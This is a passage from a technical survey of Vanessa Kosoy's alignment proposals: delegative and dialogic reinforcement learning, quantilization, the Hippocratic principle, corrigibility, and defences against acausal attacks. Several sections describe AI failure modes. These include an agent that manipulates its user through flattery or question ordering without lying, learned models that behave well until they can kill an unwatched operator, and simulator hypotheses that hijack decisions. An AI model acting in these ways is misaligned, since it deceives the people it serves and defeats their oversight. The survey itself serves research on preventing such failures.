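Because $D(t)$ must outgrow the horizon, the theorem doesn't cover cases where corruption is unavoidable, such as when someone with different values will take over as operator before the horizon ends, whatever the agent does.

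### Corruption by degrees

Kosoy left a finer treatment of corruption for later and published one in November 2017. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* starts from the advisor's behaviour. It defines a quantity $L(h,a)$, which one could call the advisor's reluctance to take action $a$ after history $h$, by

$$\alpha(a\mid h)=e^{-\beta L(h,a)}\,\max_b\,\alpha(b\mid h)$$

The advisor's favourite action has zero reluctance, and an action they would never take has infinite reluctance. In the plain version of $\beta$-rationality, reluctance must be at least the true loss for every action after every history. The new definition compares only totals. Under any policy, the discounted sum of reluctance must be at least the total loss, apart from an error that vanishes as the horizon grows.

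An advisor can therefore give useless advice in some states, provided they were reluctant enough about the steps that led there. The agent uses reluctance instead of loss to decide when to delegate. The rest of the proof needs few changes, and the requirement on $\beta$ stays the same. Kosoy gives only the modifications to the original proof.

If the advisor's behaviour in corrupt states is arbitrary, it is enough that reaching those states takes an action the advisor would never choose. The definition also covers partial corruption, so the advisor no longer has to treat mild corruption as total ruin. Suppose that flattery makes the advisor underestimate the loss of every later action by $\delta$. If this happens early, the advisor's reluctance beforehand must exceed the true losses by about $\delta t$, the sum of all the later underestimates.

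The requirement is still severe in practice. Let the horizon and $\beta$ both be a million, and let $\delta$ be a ten-thousandth of one round's reward, or $10^{-10}$. The excess reluctance is then $10^{-10}\times10^{6}=10^{-4}$. If a single step leads to the flattery, the advisor has to be $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times less likely to take it than the true loss alone would require. If it takes a hundred steps, a factor of 2.7 at each step is enough. People do not respond to slight flattery in either of these ways.

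### How little sanity is enough

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* demands less of the advisor's everyday judgement. Much as in the 2019 theorem, the advisor only has to be sane, which means avoiding lasting losses. The advisor may waste five rounds' reward, since that becomes negligible over a long horizon, but may not take an action that lowers every later reward by 1%.

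However, the post's requirement on lasting losses is stricter than DIRL's. DIRL's $\beta$-rational advisor may enter a trap with a tiny probability, but the post assumes a sane advisor, who never does. This assumption rules out Everitt's problem.

The post's condition on corruption is equally absolute. The advisor and the reward signal may both become unreliable in a set of corrupt states, but in any uncorrupted state the advisor must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt one. Each uncorrupted state must also have a nearly optimal action that is certain not to lead to a corrupt state. The agent's regret then has the same bound as without corruption.

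One reader doubted that the later work on delegation was much progress, because its guarantee seemed to require an advisor who never enters a state where the reward signal could be hacked. Kosoy asked in reply whether an agent should explore a state in which something has scrambled a person's brain so that they give high rewards. She agreed that real corruption is gradual and that advisors avoid most of it but not all, and pointed to the graded treatment in DIRL as a start.

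She herself argues that the assumption makes the theory unsuitable for AI meant to prevent catastrophes, because the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe unaided. If some disaster has a fixed chance of striking in each round, any delay in preventing it loses long-run value, so a sane advisor would have to follow the best prevention plan from the start. The later variant, in which the agent prevents catastrophes that the advisor could not, was meant to remove this restriction.

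The proof discards states the agent cannot reach from its starting point, but this step keeps traps, which the agent can easily reach but never leave. Because of this step, another commenter suspected that the theorem covers only ergodic environments, in which every state can eventually lead back to every other. That would exclude traps and make the result uninteresting. The same commenter queried the post's remark that standard regret bounds apply only to learning in episodes. The abstract of the 2019 paper, which MIRI reproduces, also mentions bounds that assume there are no traps.

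In November 2017, Kosoy published a counterexample showing that a sane advisor is not enough in arbitrary environments. The agent has three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $c$ means "commit". There are two possible universes, one where $a$ is the right choice and one where $b$ is. The agent gets no reward until it first takes $c$. If it does so after $\tau$ rounds, then for roughly the next $\tau$ rounds it gets reward in proportion to how often it has chosen the right one of $a$ and $b$. After that it gets no more reward.

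If the agent commits after 1,000 rounds, each earlier $a$ is worth one reward in the first universe and each earlier $b$ is worth one in the second. The best policy repeats the right action for a time comparable to the horizon and then commits. But a wrong choice loses only one reward, so an advisor who flips a coin between $a$ and $b$ and commits at the right moment still counts as sane. Until the commitment, this advisor and the environment behave identically in both universes, so the agent cannot tell which one it is in. However it mixes $a$ and $b$, its payoffs in the two universes add up to what the best policy would earn in one, so it loses at least half the value in at least one universe.

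A DIRL advisor would lean slightly towards the right action, and the agent could detect this over many delegations. The stricter condition on the advisor allows DIRL to cover arbitrary environments. Kosoy considered a condition in between, which would also rule out losses that are small but far in the future, and thought it might be too strict. She believed that the theory for sane advisors would extend beyond finite Markov decision processes to some partially observable environments, but did not prove this.

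### What acting cannot show

In the counterexample, the advisor knows which action is right, but this knowledge never affects what they do while it could still help. The agent could learn the right action in one round by asking, but delegation doesn't let it ask.

An agent that learns from delegated actions sees what a person does only in the situations that arise. Kosoy's theorem still holds because it assumes an advisor who plans almost perfectly, so even a trivial choice reflects the advisor's preferences about everything it might lead to. People don't plan that well, so someone's choices in their present home reveal little about how they would want to live after a stroke or in a country they have never visited. To find out by delegation, the agent would first have to bring the situation about, and if the situation is irreversible, it would learn the person's preference too late to act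 on it.

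## What do questions add to delegated actions?

In dialogic reinforcement learning (DLRL), the agent can ask the user questions as well as act, and it learns the user's values and beliefs from the replies. These replies can cover situations the user has never experienced. For example, a person who has never had a stroke can still say how they would want to live after one. Kosoy sketched the protocol in short notes from 2019 onwards and called it the alignment scheme she then found most promising. In the abstract of an August 2020 talk in the online series *AI Safety Discussion Days*, she described it as her "draft proposal for an end-to-end solution" to alignment.

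DLRL consists of a prose description, a proposed criterion of success, and one small formal game that Kosoy set as a problem for others. In her notes she defines the game precisely but proves nothing about it, and she argues only informally that the protocol would be safe and effective.

The criterion is a subjective regret bound, meaning that the user's own beliefs are the standard for judging the agent. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee of this kind in its first corollary. The DIRL agent has to infer those beliefs from the user's actions, whereas the DLRL agent can ask the user about them.

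### What a question consists of

The agent has a formal model of how the environment responds to actions, what the user values, and which events would manipulate the user or cut off reliable information from them. The model also covers the conversation itself, including how the user tends to answer. A query is a question about this model in a precise formal language, such as a request for the probability of a statement or the expected value of some quantity.

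The important queries would be far too complicated for a person to read, so the agent attaches an annotation. The annotation explains the query in ordinary language and must also convince the user that the explanation is accurate. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation. If they accept it and know the answer to the query, they give the answer.

Kosoy expects the agent and the user to build a shared language in stages. To ask about "living independently", for example, the agent could first define simpler things formally, such as getting dressed without help, and explain them in words. Once the user has agreed, it could use them in later definitions. The agent may also learn a concept from examples, provided it generalises only within a restricted class of functions.

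As with delegated actions, each answer reduces the weight of the hypotheses that implied a different answer. The agent does not need to ask a question if it can already predict the answer.

Kosoy wants questioning to work even when the user answers badly. If the user refuses a question, she would either assume that the answerable questions are enough, or compare the agent with an ideal one that knows only the answers the user could give. If the user changes their mind, the later answer overrides the earlier one. If two answers contradict each other, the agent explains the contradiction and asks the user to resolve it.

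For irreversible decisions, the agent in the first version of DLRL waits until shortly before it has to commit, describes the trade-offs between the possible answers, and asks the user for a committed answer. If the user later changes that answer, the agent recovers as much as it can.

### Four plans and one question

Suppose a user lives alone, and the agent has to prepare a plan in case they have a stroke. They could receive care at home or in a care home, and either in their own town or near their daughter. That makes four plans and four candidate reward functions, each giving 1 to a different plan and 0 to the others. The agent considers the reward functions equally likely, so if it picked a plan immediately, it would have a 25% chance of being right.

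Instead, it asks whether the user would rather have carers come to them or move into a care home. The user wants carers at home, which leaves two reward functions and raises the agent's chance of picking the right plan to 50%. The answer to a second question, about the town, rules out one of the two.

If the agent can only watch, it needs some present choice that people with these reward functions would make differently. Suppose that each day the user spends an hour either adapting the house for a wheelchair or getting to know a local care home. Suppose also that, if the stroke were certain, the wrong task would be as bad for the user as the wrong drink was for the advisor in the tea and coffee example, so the user would choose the right task 73% of the time. The agent would then be 99% sure of the user's reward function after about eleven days.

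But if the stroke has only a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss from the wrong task is a hundred times smaller, and the user chooses the right task just 50.25% of the time. The agent then needs about 90,000 days, or nearly 250 years, to learn what it learned from the first question in one round.

The example favours questions, because it assumes that the user understood the question and knew the answer.

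### The problem Kosoy posed

Kosoy's formal game has a set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions, a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of queries and a set $\mathcal{N}$ of annotations. A world specifies a reward between 0 and 1 for every action and a label for every pair of query and annotation:

$$W=[0,1]^{\mathcal{A}}\times\{\text{good},\text{bad},\text{ugly}\}^{\mathcal{Q}\times\mathcal{N}}$$

The user can answer good pairs but not bad ones, and an ugly pair loses the game. Each query $q$ has a fixed meaning, a function $\sigma(q)$ that assigns a number to every world. A hypothesis is a probability distribution over worlds. One hypothesis, $h^*$, represents the user's beliefs, but the agent doesn't know which and has only a prior $\zeta$ over the hypotheses.

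In each round the agent either takes an action, which gives a reward and ends the game, or makes an annotated query. If the pair is good, the agent receives $\mathbb{E}_{h^*}[\sigma(q)]$, the value the user expects. If it is bad, the agent receives nothing, and if it is ugly, the game ends with a reward of 0. The agent should make few queries and also keep its regret small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h^*\sim\zeta}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbb{E}_{h^*}[r(a)]-\mathbb{E}_{h^*}[r_{\text{agent}}]\Big]$$

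Here $r(a)$ is the reward for action $a$, and $r_{\text{agent}}$ is the reward the agent ends up with.

Kosoy asks how many queries the agent needs, which is its sample complexity. She asks for assumptions that make a useful bound provable, and for proofs that no algorithm can beat a certain bound. She suggests starting with bounds that depend on the sizes of the sets, then looking for a finer measure like VC dimension, which describes how rich a set of classifiers is.

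If every query were available and good, one query would be enough to identify the right plan among the four. The agent could number the plans from 1 to 4, multiply each plan's reward by its number, and ask for the expected total, which would be the number of the right plan. A similar trick works for any finite set of hypotheses, because the user replies with an exact number. Any interesting bound therefore has to come from limits on what the user can answer.

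Next, suppose there are 1,000 annotated queries, only one is good, and the agent has no idea which. If the others are bad, it can try them one by one and finds the good one after about 500 attempts on average. If the others are ugly, its first query ends the game 999 times out of 1,000. Guessing a plan is then better, with an expected reward of 0.25, and no algorithm can beat that. This is the same problem as the two-world trap, except that the fatal move is a question instead of an action.

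The agent can solve this problem if it has one query that it knows is good. Queries may refer to any feature of the world, including the labels of other queries, so the agent can use the known query to ask which of the thousand is good, ask that one next, and then choose the right plan. These two queries raise its expected reward from 0.25 to 1. A useful theorem would therefore need some assumption about which questions are safe at the start, much as the delegation theorems need an assumption about the advisor.

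Recent work on choosing questions addresses a neighbouring problem. *Alignment between human and agent* (2025) proposes that a language model choose its questions by their expected value of information, which measures how much the user's response may improve the agent's decision. In the usual notation, with $y$ for the answer, this is

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[r(a)\mid y]\Big]-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$$

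The first question about the stroke raises the best expected reward from 0.25 to 0.5, so its value is 0.25. This value is often intractable to compute, and *Alignment between human and agent* discusses approximations.

The formula gives the agent a way to rank questions, whereas Kosoy wants to know how many questions any method would need. It counts only what the agent learns, not any harm the question does to the user. If the agent applies it to one question at a time, the safe query in the last example scores zero, because knowing which of the thousand is good doesn't in itself help to choose a plan. The agent has to plan two questions ahead to see the query's value.

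### Why a question can do harm

The "ugly" label refers to the practical danger that a question could manipulate the user. Reading a text can change what a person believes and wants. If the agent searched an enormous number of texts for the question that looked most useful, it might find one that works by manipulation.

Kosoy's safeguard against manipulative questions is quantilization. The agent ranks the questions in some ordinary distribution by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top slice. Suppose one question in a thousand in that distribution is useful and one in a billion is manipulative. Sampling from the top thousandth makes any question at most a thousand times likelier, so the agent's chance of asking a manipulative one is at most one in a million. Kosoy's key assumption is that useful questions are much easier to find than malicious ones. As the agent learns what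 corrupts the user, it can avoid corrupting questions more reliably and choose better ones.

A commenter under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* doubts that quantilization stays safe when an agent repeats it. The commenter argues that a single mild step gives a slightly lucky imitation of a human, but many steps can produce an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like behaviours to serve its own purposes. The risk does compound, since three questions in a row, each from the top thousandth, can make a particular sequence up to a billion times likelier. If three harmless-looking questions manipulate the user only in combination, a sequence that would otherwise occur once in a billion times could become almost certain.

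According to the same commenter, Kosoy replied that one of her later delegative protocols avoids the problem because it relies on the human to estimate expected value. DLRL also relies on the user's estimates, but a manipulative series of questions would corrupt them.

DLRL does not use delegation to decide which questions are safe. Its closest counterpart to delegation is the baseline policy, such as doing nothing or imitating a human, which the agent follows at first in its ordinary actions and leaves only as it learns what is safe. Kosoy had earlier considered using the advisor more directly. In a discussion of DRL, a critic imagined an advisor who doesn't realise that a gadget the AI has built is a self-replicating robot. Kosoy replied that she pictured the advisor keeping a diary and acting on a complicated plan only after writing out the reasoning. The agent would have to justify its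 own plans in the diary, using only explanations the advisor could have written.

Kosoy thought this protection was insufficient, because the agent could write down every argument the advisor might think of for a plan and omit all those against it. Her remedy draws on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In DLRL, the agent accompanies each annotation with text that tries to refute it. A debate judge may have to assess difficult claims about the world, while the DLRL user mainly assesses whether a translation is faithful and then reports their own beliefs. She suggests that a theory of this step could treat a one-sided argument as selectively reported evidence.

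Debate also makes guarantees harder to prove. Kosoy pointed out that an agent can become certain how the user would respond to a query, but cannot, in the worst case, become certain that no rebuttal would change that response. If DLRL needs debate, a worst-case safety guarantee may be impossible.

### Whether the user and the agent mean the same thing

The user cannot read the formal query, and judges the annotation by an explanation and a refutation that both come from the agent. Their acceptance therefore shows only that the annotation is convincing, not that it is correct. Kosoy's notes do not solve this problem, but she sees a strong connection between it and transparency research, which tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people.

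She also raised a subtler difficulty, which is that many queries concern what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way, and the user may understand that "if" differently from the agent. Suppose an insurer studies the agent's program before offering the user a contract. Asked what would happen if the agent later broke the terms, the user might reason that the contract would already be signed, or that the insurer would have foreseen the breach and not offered the contract.

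Kosoy's solution is to treat the user as choosing the agent's whole policy by programming it. The user's beliefs then specify what would follow from each policy. She translates these beliefs for the agent using infra-Bayesianism, in which the agent plans for the worst case. An imagined opponent guesses the agent's policy in advance, and the world behaves as the user believes it would under the guessed policy. If the agent ever departs from the guess, it enters a state of maximal reward called Nirvana. Wrong guesses therefore never produce the worst case, and the agent can plan as if the guess were right.

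One commenter found this distasteful and compared it to a proof by contradiction where a direct proof should exist. Kosoy wasn't sure she liked Nirvana either, and said she would be interested in a solution without it.

Another concern is that an agent that optimises according to a user's beliefs may be unable to use models more detailed than the user's own. Kosoy responds by letting the user's beliefs refer to computations that the user cannot carry out. For example, a user may not know whether a drug will bind to a protein, but believe that a certain simulation would show whether it does. The agent can run the simulation and act on the result.

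### Futures the user has never met

The user's answer about life after a stroke is a prediction, and they may feel differently when the time comes. People also change their minds in ways that don't resemble Bayesian updating, so there may be no single set of beliefs by which to measure the agent's regret.

Kosoy proposes treating the user after each possible history as a separate player in a game, with their own beliefs and reward function. An outcome of the game is a policy for the agent. Regret adds up how far the agent's choices fall short of the game's equilibrium at each point that actually occurs, using the user's beliefs and preferences at that point. If the user updates by Bayes' rule, this gives the ordinary subjective regret.

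In this model, a person's stated values can change because they learn more about what they valued all along or because their values themselves change. Either could explain why someone says after a stroke that life is better than they had feared. The agent has a reason to encourage the first kind of change and avoid the second. The model also makes a separate commitment mechanism unnecessary, because the agent can decide whether to wait based on how reliable the user currently expects their later beliefs to be.

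However, the distinction depends on the user's beliefs about their own values. A user who can't tell whether they would be learning about their values or changing them can't give the agent much guidance. Kosoy finds it plausible that only agents who use language have values that are well defined beyond the life they actually lead, but leaves this philosophical question open.

### Manipulation without lies

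The user may also question the agent, which translates the question into the formal language, justifies the translation, and answers as well as it can. This is meant to keep the user informed, but a truthful answer can be harmful. For example, a detailed description of a possible future may contain something that would manipulate the user. Kosoy suggests either restricting the channel to small amounts of data or shaping the agent's prior so that it can recognise the danger, refuse or censor the answer, and warn of a possible hazard. Under the second option, the user has to trust the agent's choice of what to leave out.

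Kosoy concedes that the order of two ordinary questions can also change how people answer them. She argues that if a person's beliefs are incoherent and allow several equally plausible interpretations, learning any one of them should be good enough. That is reasonable if the order is accidental. But suppose the user in the stroke example chooses home care if asked first about comfort, and a care home if asked first about the burden on their daughter. An agent that controls the order then also controls which plan it will follow, without saying anything false.

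Kosoy claims that DLRL has an advantage over methods in which an AI predicts what a person would write after thinking for a long time. The predicted future might contain a hostile AI, which could have written the text. DLRL may also use predictions of the user's later beliefs, but if the user knows such an attack is possible, their present beliefs reflect that risk and the agent takes it into account. This defence does not cover dangers the user has never thought of.

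### When the assumptions fail

In a variant meant to make the agent easier to shut down, Kosoy gives a small prior probability to a universe called W, in which all the designers' other assumptions are wrong and shutting down is far better than anything else. She assumes that the user understands the question "W?" perfectly, without an annotation. If the agent thinks it likely enough that the user would answer yes at any uncorrupted point in the future, it shuts down immediately. The prior also makes shutdown attractive in corrupt futures, so the agent can't avoid shutting down by concluding that most futures are corrupt. Kosoy says this only adds protection to a system that is already close to safe, because a user might not confirm W until after a catastrophe.

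One commenter objected that the design has many parts and would benefit from a proof that it is the universal answer to some formal question. Kosoy replied that she doubted alignment reduces to extremely simple assumptions, and that most parts reflect something specific about the user. The design includes dialogue, she said, because the user has language, quantilization and debate because others can manipulate the user, and a way to handle contradictions because the user has limited access to their own beliefs. Her reply explains why the parts are there, but not whether they work together.

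Kosoy herself identified a more basic weakness in the subjective regret bound, which is that it depends on the agent modelling the user's beliefs accurately. If those beliefs are too complex, the bound guarantees nothing, and an agent might be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without being able to know that it shouldn't. She therefore added a second requirement, that running the agent should not make things worse than leaving it switched off.

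## Can delegation ensure that an assistant does no worse than its user alone?

In a 2021 note, Kosoy developed this second requirement into what she calls the Hippocratic principle, which is that, judged by the user's own beliefs, an AI should on average leave things no worse than the user would have acting alone. An agent that hands every decision back to the user satisfies the principle without being useful, so the interesting question is how much an agent can achieve while satisfying it.

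She argues for the principle by considering a user who has a Hippocratic AI and is deciding whether to run it or keep looking for a better design. The user could look for a better design without the AI, so the principle implies that running the AI is at least as good as continuing to look. The user therefore doesn't have to show that this is the best AI possible, but they do have to be convinced that it satisfies the principle, and the argument doesn't help with that.

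### What the condition rules out

The formal setting extends DIRL. The user and the AI share one set of input and output channels, such as a single keyboard and screen, and the AI can switch control between them. Kosoy requires that

$$\forall T:\quad \mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}^{\pi^u_\upsilon}_{\mu_\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi^a}_{\mu_\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]\big)_+\Big]\;\le\;\epsilon$$

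The universe $\upsilon$ is drawn from the AI's prior $\zeta$, and its environment is $\mu_\upsilon$. $\pi^u_\upsilon$ is what the user would do alone in that universe, and $\pi^a$ is the AI's policy. Someone stops the experiment and looks at the result at time $T$, when the situation has value $V_\upsilon(T)$ to the user. The subscript $+$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance.

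The subscript prevents the AI from trading harm in one universe for benefit in another. Suppose the AI considers two universes equally likely, and would do better than the user by 0.5 in one and worse by 0.2 in the other. The average change is a gain of 0.15, which an ordinary expected-value maximiser would accept. But the left-hand side counts only the harm, so it equals 0.1, and a tolerance of 0.01 rules the policy out.

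The condition must also hold for every $T$, so the AI can't make things worse now and repair them later. It can still pursue a plan whose benefits come slowly, provided the user would be no worse off if they took over at any point along the way. A commenter pointed out the similarity to "non-obstruction", the idea that an AI should not get in the way of whatever people turn out to want. Kosoy agreed, and described a Hippocratic AI as one that is continuously non-obstructive for all the values and beliefs the user could plausibly have.

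### Timeline-driven learning

To show that an AI can satisfy the principle without simply delegating everything, Kosoy outlines a protocol called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning (HTDL). She argues for it informally and does not prove a theorem about it. The user has a task that either succeeds or fails, such as building a defence against hostile AI. The protocol works as follows:

1. The user reports a timeline, which gives, for every future date, the probability that they will have succeeded or failed by then if they carry on alone.
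2. The AI watches the user work. It learns to predict what they would do in each situation and what they would report afterwards.
3. The AI plans a short manoeuvre, after which the user would take over again. It considers the things the user might do in that time, ranks them by the chance of success it expects the user to report at the end, and picks at random from the top slice. This is quantilization, which DLRL also uses.
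4. It chooses the size of the slice so that the expected gain outweighs the risk. A slice of 100% is just the user's own behaviour, so the AI can always fall back on that.
5. After the manoeuvre the user reports a new timeline, and the AI may start another one.

The AI picks from a slice of the options instead of taking the top one because the reports can be wrong. The AI or someone else may manipulate the user or hack the channel, and Kosoy counts any such corruption as failure. A commenter gives the example of a cannabis brownie, which would make the user more optimistic about the task but less likely to finish it. An AI that maximised the reported chance of success would give the user the brownie.

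Quantilization limits this danger. If the chance of corruption is $c$ while the user acts alone, and the AI picks from the top fraction $\varphi$ of the user's behaviour, the AI's chance of corruption is at most $c/\varphi$. The AI can bound $c$ using the user's reported chance of failing in the near future, because corruption is a form of failure.

For example, suppose the user gives themselves a 20% chance of eventual success and a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing within the next day. One in twenty of the ways they might spend that day would raise their estimate to 22%. If the AI picks from that twentieth, the chance of corruption is at most $0.00001/0.05=0.02\%$, a hundredth of the two-percentage-point gain. After ten such days the estimate might be 40%, with a total risk of corruption of no more than 0.2%.

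If the AI instead applied the same slice to the whole project at once, the relevant failure probability would be 80% and the bound would be $0.8/0.05=16$, which guarantees nothing. Something might then have corrupted the report on most of the paths that end in a report of success. Kosoy therefore makes the user report a timeline and not just a single probability. On a hard task people often expect to fail eventually but not this week, so an improved forecast at the end of the week is probably genuine.

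The protocol can outperform the user because it regularly produces days as good as those the user has only by luck. The user would have a day that good one time in twenty, and ten in a row about once in ten trillion attempts.

That figure also shows how far the AI has moved from anything the user would do, which brings back the objection to repeated quantilization. Kosoy answered that objection with the HTDL protocol, according to a comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. The user reports afresh before each manoeuvre, so the risks add up instead of multiplying. If the last two manoeuvres have brought the user to the brink of being manipulated, the user should report a higher risk of short-term failure, and the AI should hold back. But this works only if the user can tell that they are on the brink.

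A commenter on Kosoy's note worried about an AI that strongly wants an outcome people would find frightening, and looks for a way to reach it without frightening anyone. Kosoy replied that each manoeuvre of the AI in HTDL aims only at the user's evaluation when that manoeuvre ends, so the AI does not choose a distant goal and steer towards it. The commenter accepted this, and remarked that it relies heavily on the user's estimates.

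### What the guarantee costs, and what it misses

The same commenter pointed out that chess programs beat people partly by making moves that people consider bad. In chess, an HTDL agent would repeatedly look for a short sequence of moves leading to a position that the user rates highly but would need luck to reach. Kosoy expects this to produce much better play than the user's, though worse than a program that simply tries to win. She admits that such an AI might not be able to compete with an unconstrained, unaligned one, but thinks it "might be good enough". She also calls quantilization only an existence proof. An AI that maximised the user's values under the Hippocratic constraint might find better strategies, for instance by assuming that the user is roughly rational.

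An AI could also do more if the user could rely on judgements they can't make themselves. Kosoy prefers a model in which the AI has access to actions and observations that the user lacks. As in DLRL, these can include the results of computations that the user trusts but can't carry out, such as an exhaustive search of a chess game. She says that formalising this requires infra-Bayesianism, because the user is uncertain what such a computation will output. She rejects a model in which people are good at evaluating plans but bad at finding them, and so can leave the search to the AI, because people sometimes evaluate badly too.

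A more serious weakness is that the standard depends on the user's beliefs, which can be wrong. In the example above, suppose the true daily chance of corruption is 1% rather than 1 in 100,000, because of a danger the user has never thought of. The top twentieth of the user's behaviour might contain all of that 1%, and the AI would then corrupt the user with probability up to $0.01/0.05=20\%$ in a single day. Quantilization can therefore make the AI up to twenty times as dangerous as the user working alone, even though the AI does no harm by the user's beliefs.

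Kosoy gives the same defence she gave for DIRL, that people have only their own beliefs to go by when they decide whether to run an AI. As with DIRL, this defence doesn't protect a user whose beliefs are bad.

### Why it would not resist correction

Corrigibility usually means that an AI does not resist when its designers modify it. Kosoy finds this idea paradoxical, because designers want to modify an AI when they may have made mistakes in building it, and those mistakes might also have destroyed its corrigibility. She concludes that corrigibility is well defined only if we assume that certain parts of the design are free of error, and she calls the Hippocratic principle "a particular crystallization" of corrigibility.

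The principle assumes that the AI has some reliable, though possibly incomplete, information about the user's policy and preferences. If that information is unreliable, the principle gives no protection, so it offers less than people often hope for from corrigibility.

Given that assumption, the AI has little room to resist. Because the formal condition counts only harm, the AI must be confident that resisting is harmless, not just beneficial on average. To resist, an HTDL agent would need a strategy that stays close to what the user might have done and ends with the user reporting better prospects. Kosoy thinks such a strategy is unlikely to exist.

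### How a hypothesis can attack

The Hippocratic condition averages over the AI's prior, so its protection of the user is only as good as that prior. In an acausal attack, a hypothesis containing a hostile agent gains enough credence to steer the AI.

The hostile agent is typically a simulator. According to the hypothesis, another civilisation is running a simulation that generates everything the AI observes. The simulation matches the real world exactly until the AI faces an important decision, and then the simulators reward whatever action serves their own purposes. They have no physical contact with the AI's world and influence it only because the AI reasons about what they would do, which is why their influence is called "acausal".

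*Formal Inner Alignment Prospectus* gives a smaller-scale example of the same mechanism. If someone asks a model what a villain called Dr Nefarious will do, a correct prediction lets Dr Nefarious choose what the questioner reads, and the questioner can avoid this only by not asking.

A learner that trusts its most probable hypothesis is vulnerable because the hostile hypothesis predicts as well as the true one until the attack. Suppose the prior favours simple hypotheses, and the hostile one takes ten fewer bits to write down. The learner then considers it $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as likely as the true one, and no observation before the attack changes that ratio. When the important decision comes, the learner does what the simulators want. The next observation refutes the hypothesis, but this is too late if the action led into a trap. Standard results in learning theory limit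 how many mistakes such a learner makes, but they don't rule out a single irreversible one.

### Handing control back on disagreement

Kosoy's delegative agents consider more than the most probable hypothesis. In the 2019 algorithm, the agent acts only if the action is safe under every hypothesis it has not discarded. Kosoy calls this approach confidence thresholds. Suppose that the hostile hypothesis has 99.9% of the credence and the true one has 0.1%, which is above the threshold for discarding it. At the critical moment, the two hypotheses give different predictions of what the advisor would do, so the agent delegates. The advisor does something the hostile hypothesis did not predict, so one delegation is enough to foil the attack.

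Kosoy had already claimed in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that DIRL is "to some extent" effective against acausal attack. She reasoned that the theorem holds for any prior that gives the true universe some weight, so hostile hypotheses can delay the agent but cannot change what it does in the limit. The possible delay depends on their share of the prior. She wanted a bound on the damage an adversary could do by controlling a given share, but left it for future work.

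An agent may have to delegate a very large number of times. A commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) imagines $N$ equally likely hypotheses about a person, of which one is true, and a series of $N$ decisions. At one decision, which the agent can't identify in advance, all the false hypotheses support the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single false hypothesis conflicts with the right action. In both cases one hypothesis conflicts with the rest, and the agent can't tell whether it is the true one, so it must ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows in inverse proportion to the prior probability of the true hypothesis, which the commenter thinks could be below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

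Kosoy answered with a cheaper rule for a simplified case, in which the AI predicts which of two actions, 0 or 1, the user would take, and every hypothesis makes a definite prediction. She assumes that the true hypothesis has prior probability at least $\delta$ and that all the hostile ones together have at most $\varepsilon$. She also assumes that asking the user never does harm, and that the AI would be safe if it used any part of its prior free of hostile hypotheses. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the total prior probability of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1. The AI does the following:

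- If $p_0>p_1+\varepsilon$, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1, it chooses 0.
- If $p_1>p_0+\varepsilon$, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 0, it chooses 1.
- Otherwise it asks the user.

A margin of $\varepsilon$ is more than the hostile hypotheses could produce between them, so the AI never acts on their votes alone. At first, each question removes about half of the surviving probability, because the two sides are nearly equal whenever the AI asks. After roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions only about $\varepsilon$ is left, and each further question eliminates at least one hypothesis of size $\delta$ or more. The total is about

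$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 1,000 and $\delta$ is 1 in 100,000, that comes to about 110 questions. An AI that asked at every disagreement might need nearly 100,000.

Kosoy presents this as a sketch and questions two of its assumptions. A series of actions can be dangerous even if each came from a different harmless hypothesis. An AI pressing a key is also a physically different event from a person pressing it, and an attacker might exploit the difference.

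### Imitators that ask when their models disagree

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* announces a paper on a learner that imitates a human demonstrator. The learner is meant to address the danger that training selects a model with its own goals, which behaves well until it can safely stop. It keeps a set of its most probable models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the learner takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

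As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability under the imitator is bounded above, and that the imitator asks the demonstrator less and less often. The proof doesn't assume that the environment resets.

Kosoy commented that this was "exactly the method" of her 2019 paper and, before that, of DIRL. But the imitator only has to copy the demonstrator, whereas her agents are meant to do nearly as well as possible even though their advisors do not. She therefore needs stronger assumptions about the advisor.

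Her guarantees also allow an agent to be far more dangerous than its advisor. In the same discussion she put the chance that a DIRL advisor takes an unsafe action at roughly $e^{-\beta}$ per round, and the chance that the agent does so over its whole horizon at roughly $t^{2/3}/\beta$. If $\beta$ and $t$ are both a million, the advisor's chance is practically zero while the agent's bound is 1%, which is a small loss when measured as regret. The imitator comes closer to the Hippocratic principle here, though it can't do much better than its demonstrator. HTDL lies between the two, since it starts from the user's behaviour and departs from it by a known factor.

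Both methods fail if the true hypothesis drops out of the set that the agent consults. One commenter described ten billion equally likely models, only one of which is true. All the others behave well until the operator is distracted and then choose to kill the operator. If the imitator keeps only ten thousand models, the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. Without it, the remaining models agree and the imitator has no reason to ask. A threshold low enough to keep all ten billion avoids this failure, but the imitator may then have to ask more often.

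It is also unclear how to apply the method to neural networks, because it relies on disagreement between models and training normally produces only one. Kosoy suggested training several from random starting points and checking whether they agree, but conceded that this would carry no formal guarantee. Another commenter replied that networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject the broader claim that advanced imitators could cause human extinction. The arguments they dispute include Paul Christiano's "Cartesian Demon Argument" of 2016.

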